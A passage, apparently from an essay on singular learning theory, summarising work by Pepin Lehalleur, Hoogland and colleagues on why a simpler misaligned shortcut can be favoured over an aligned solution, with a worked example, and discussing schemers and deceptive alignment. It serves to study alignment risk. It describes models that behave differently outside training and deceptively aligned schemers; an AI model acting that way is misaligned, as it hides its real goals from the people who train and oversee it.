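Researchers have mostly used singular learning theory to warn about misalignment, not to argue that deceptive models are unlikely. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't establish a model's safety by testing alone, because two networks with the same training performance may compute their answers differently and behave differently outside training. They quote Watanabe's remark that in singular models "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined," so inspecting the parameters doesn't show whether a model has learned what its designer intended.

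In their main argument, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a slightly lower loss. Following human values may require many rules and exceptions, while a shortcut that works on most training inputs can use fewer effective parameters. A Bayesian learner trades off loss against complexity, so it gives the shortcut more probability until it has seen enough data. If the aligned solution's λ is higher by 1,000 and its loss is lower by 0.0001 nats per example, the learner needs about 190 million examples to favor the aligned solution. They add that pruning or rounding a model's weights, as developers do to run it on a phone, also trades accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

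Here the preference for simplicity works against alignment, the reverse of the argument from extra machinery. The two are consistent because the misaligned solution in this example is a shortcut with a higher loss, not a schemer, and more data eventually rule it out. If a schemer has the same loss as the honest model, more data of the same kind only strengthen whatever preference the difference in λ creates. If λ is also equal, the preference comes from the one-off costs and doesn't grow with more data.

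Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list deception among the risks of shaping models only through their data, but they don't estimate a learning coefficient for a deceptive model or say whether it would be higher or lower than an honest one's. Citing earlier work by Hubinger and others, they say that many ways of generalizing fit the training data, so the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on the biases of training. They describe the result about shortcuts as a proof of concept and acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favors.
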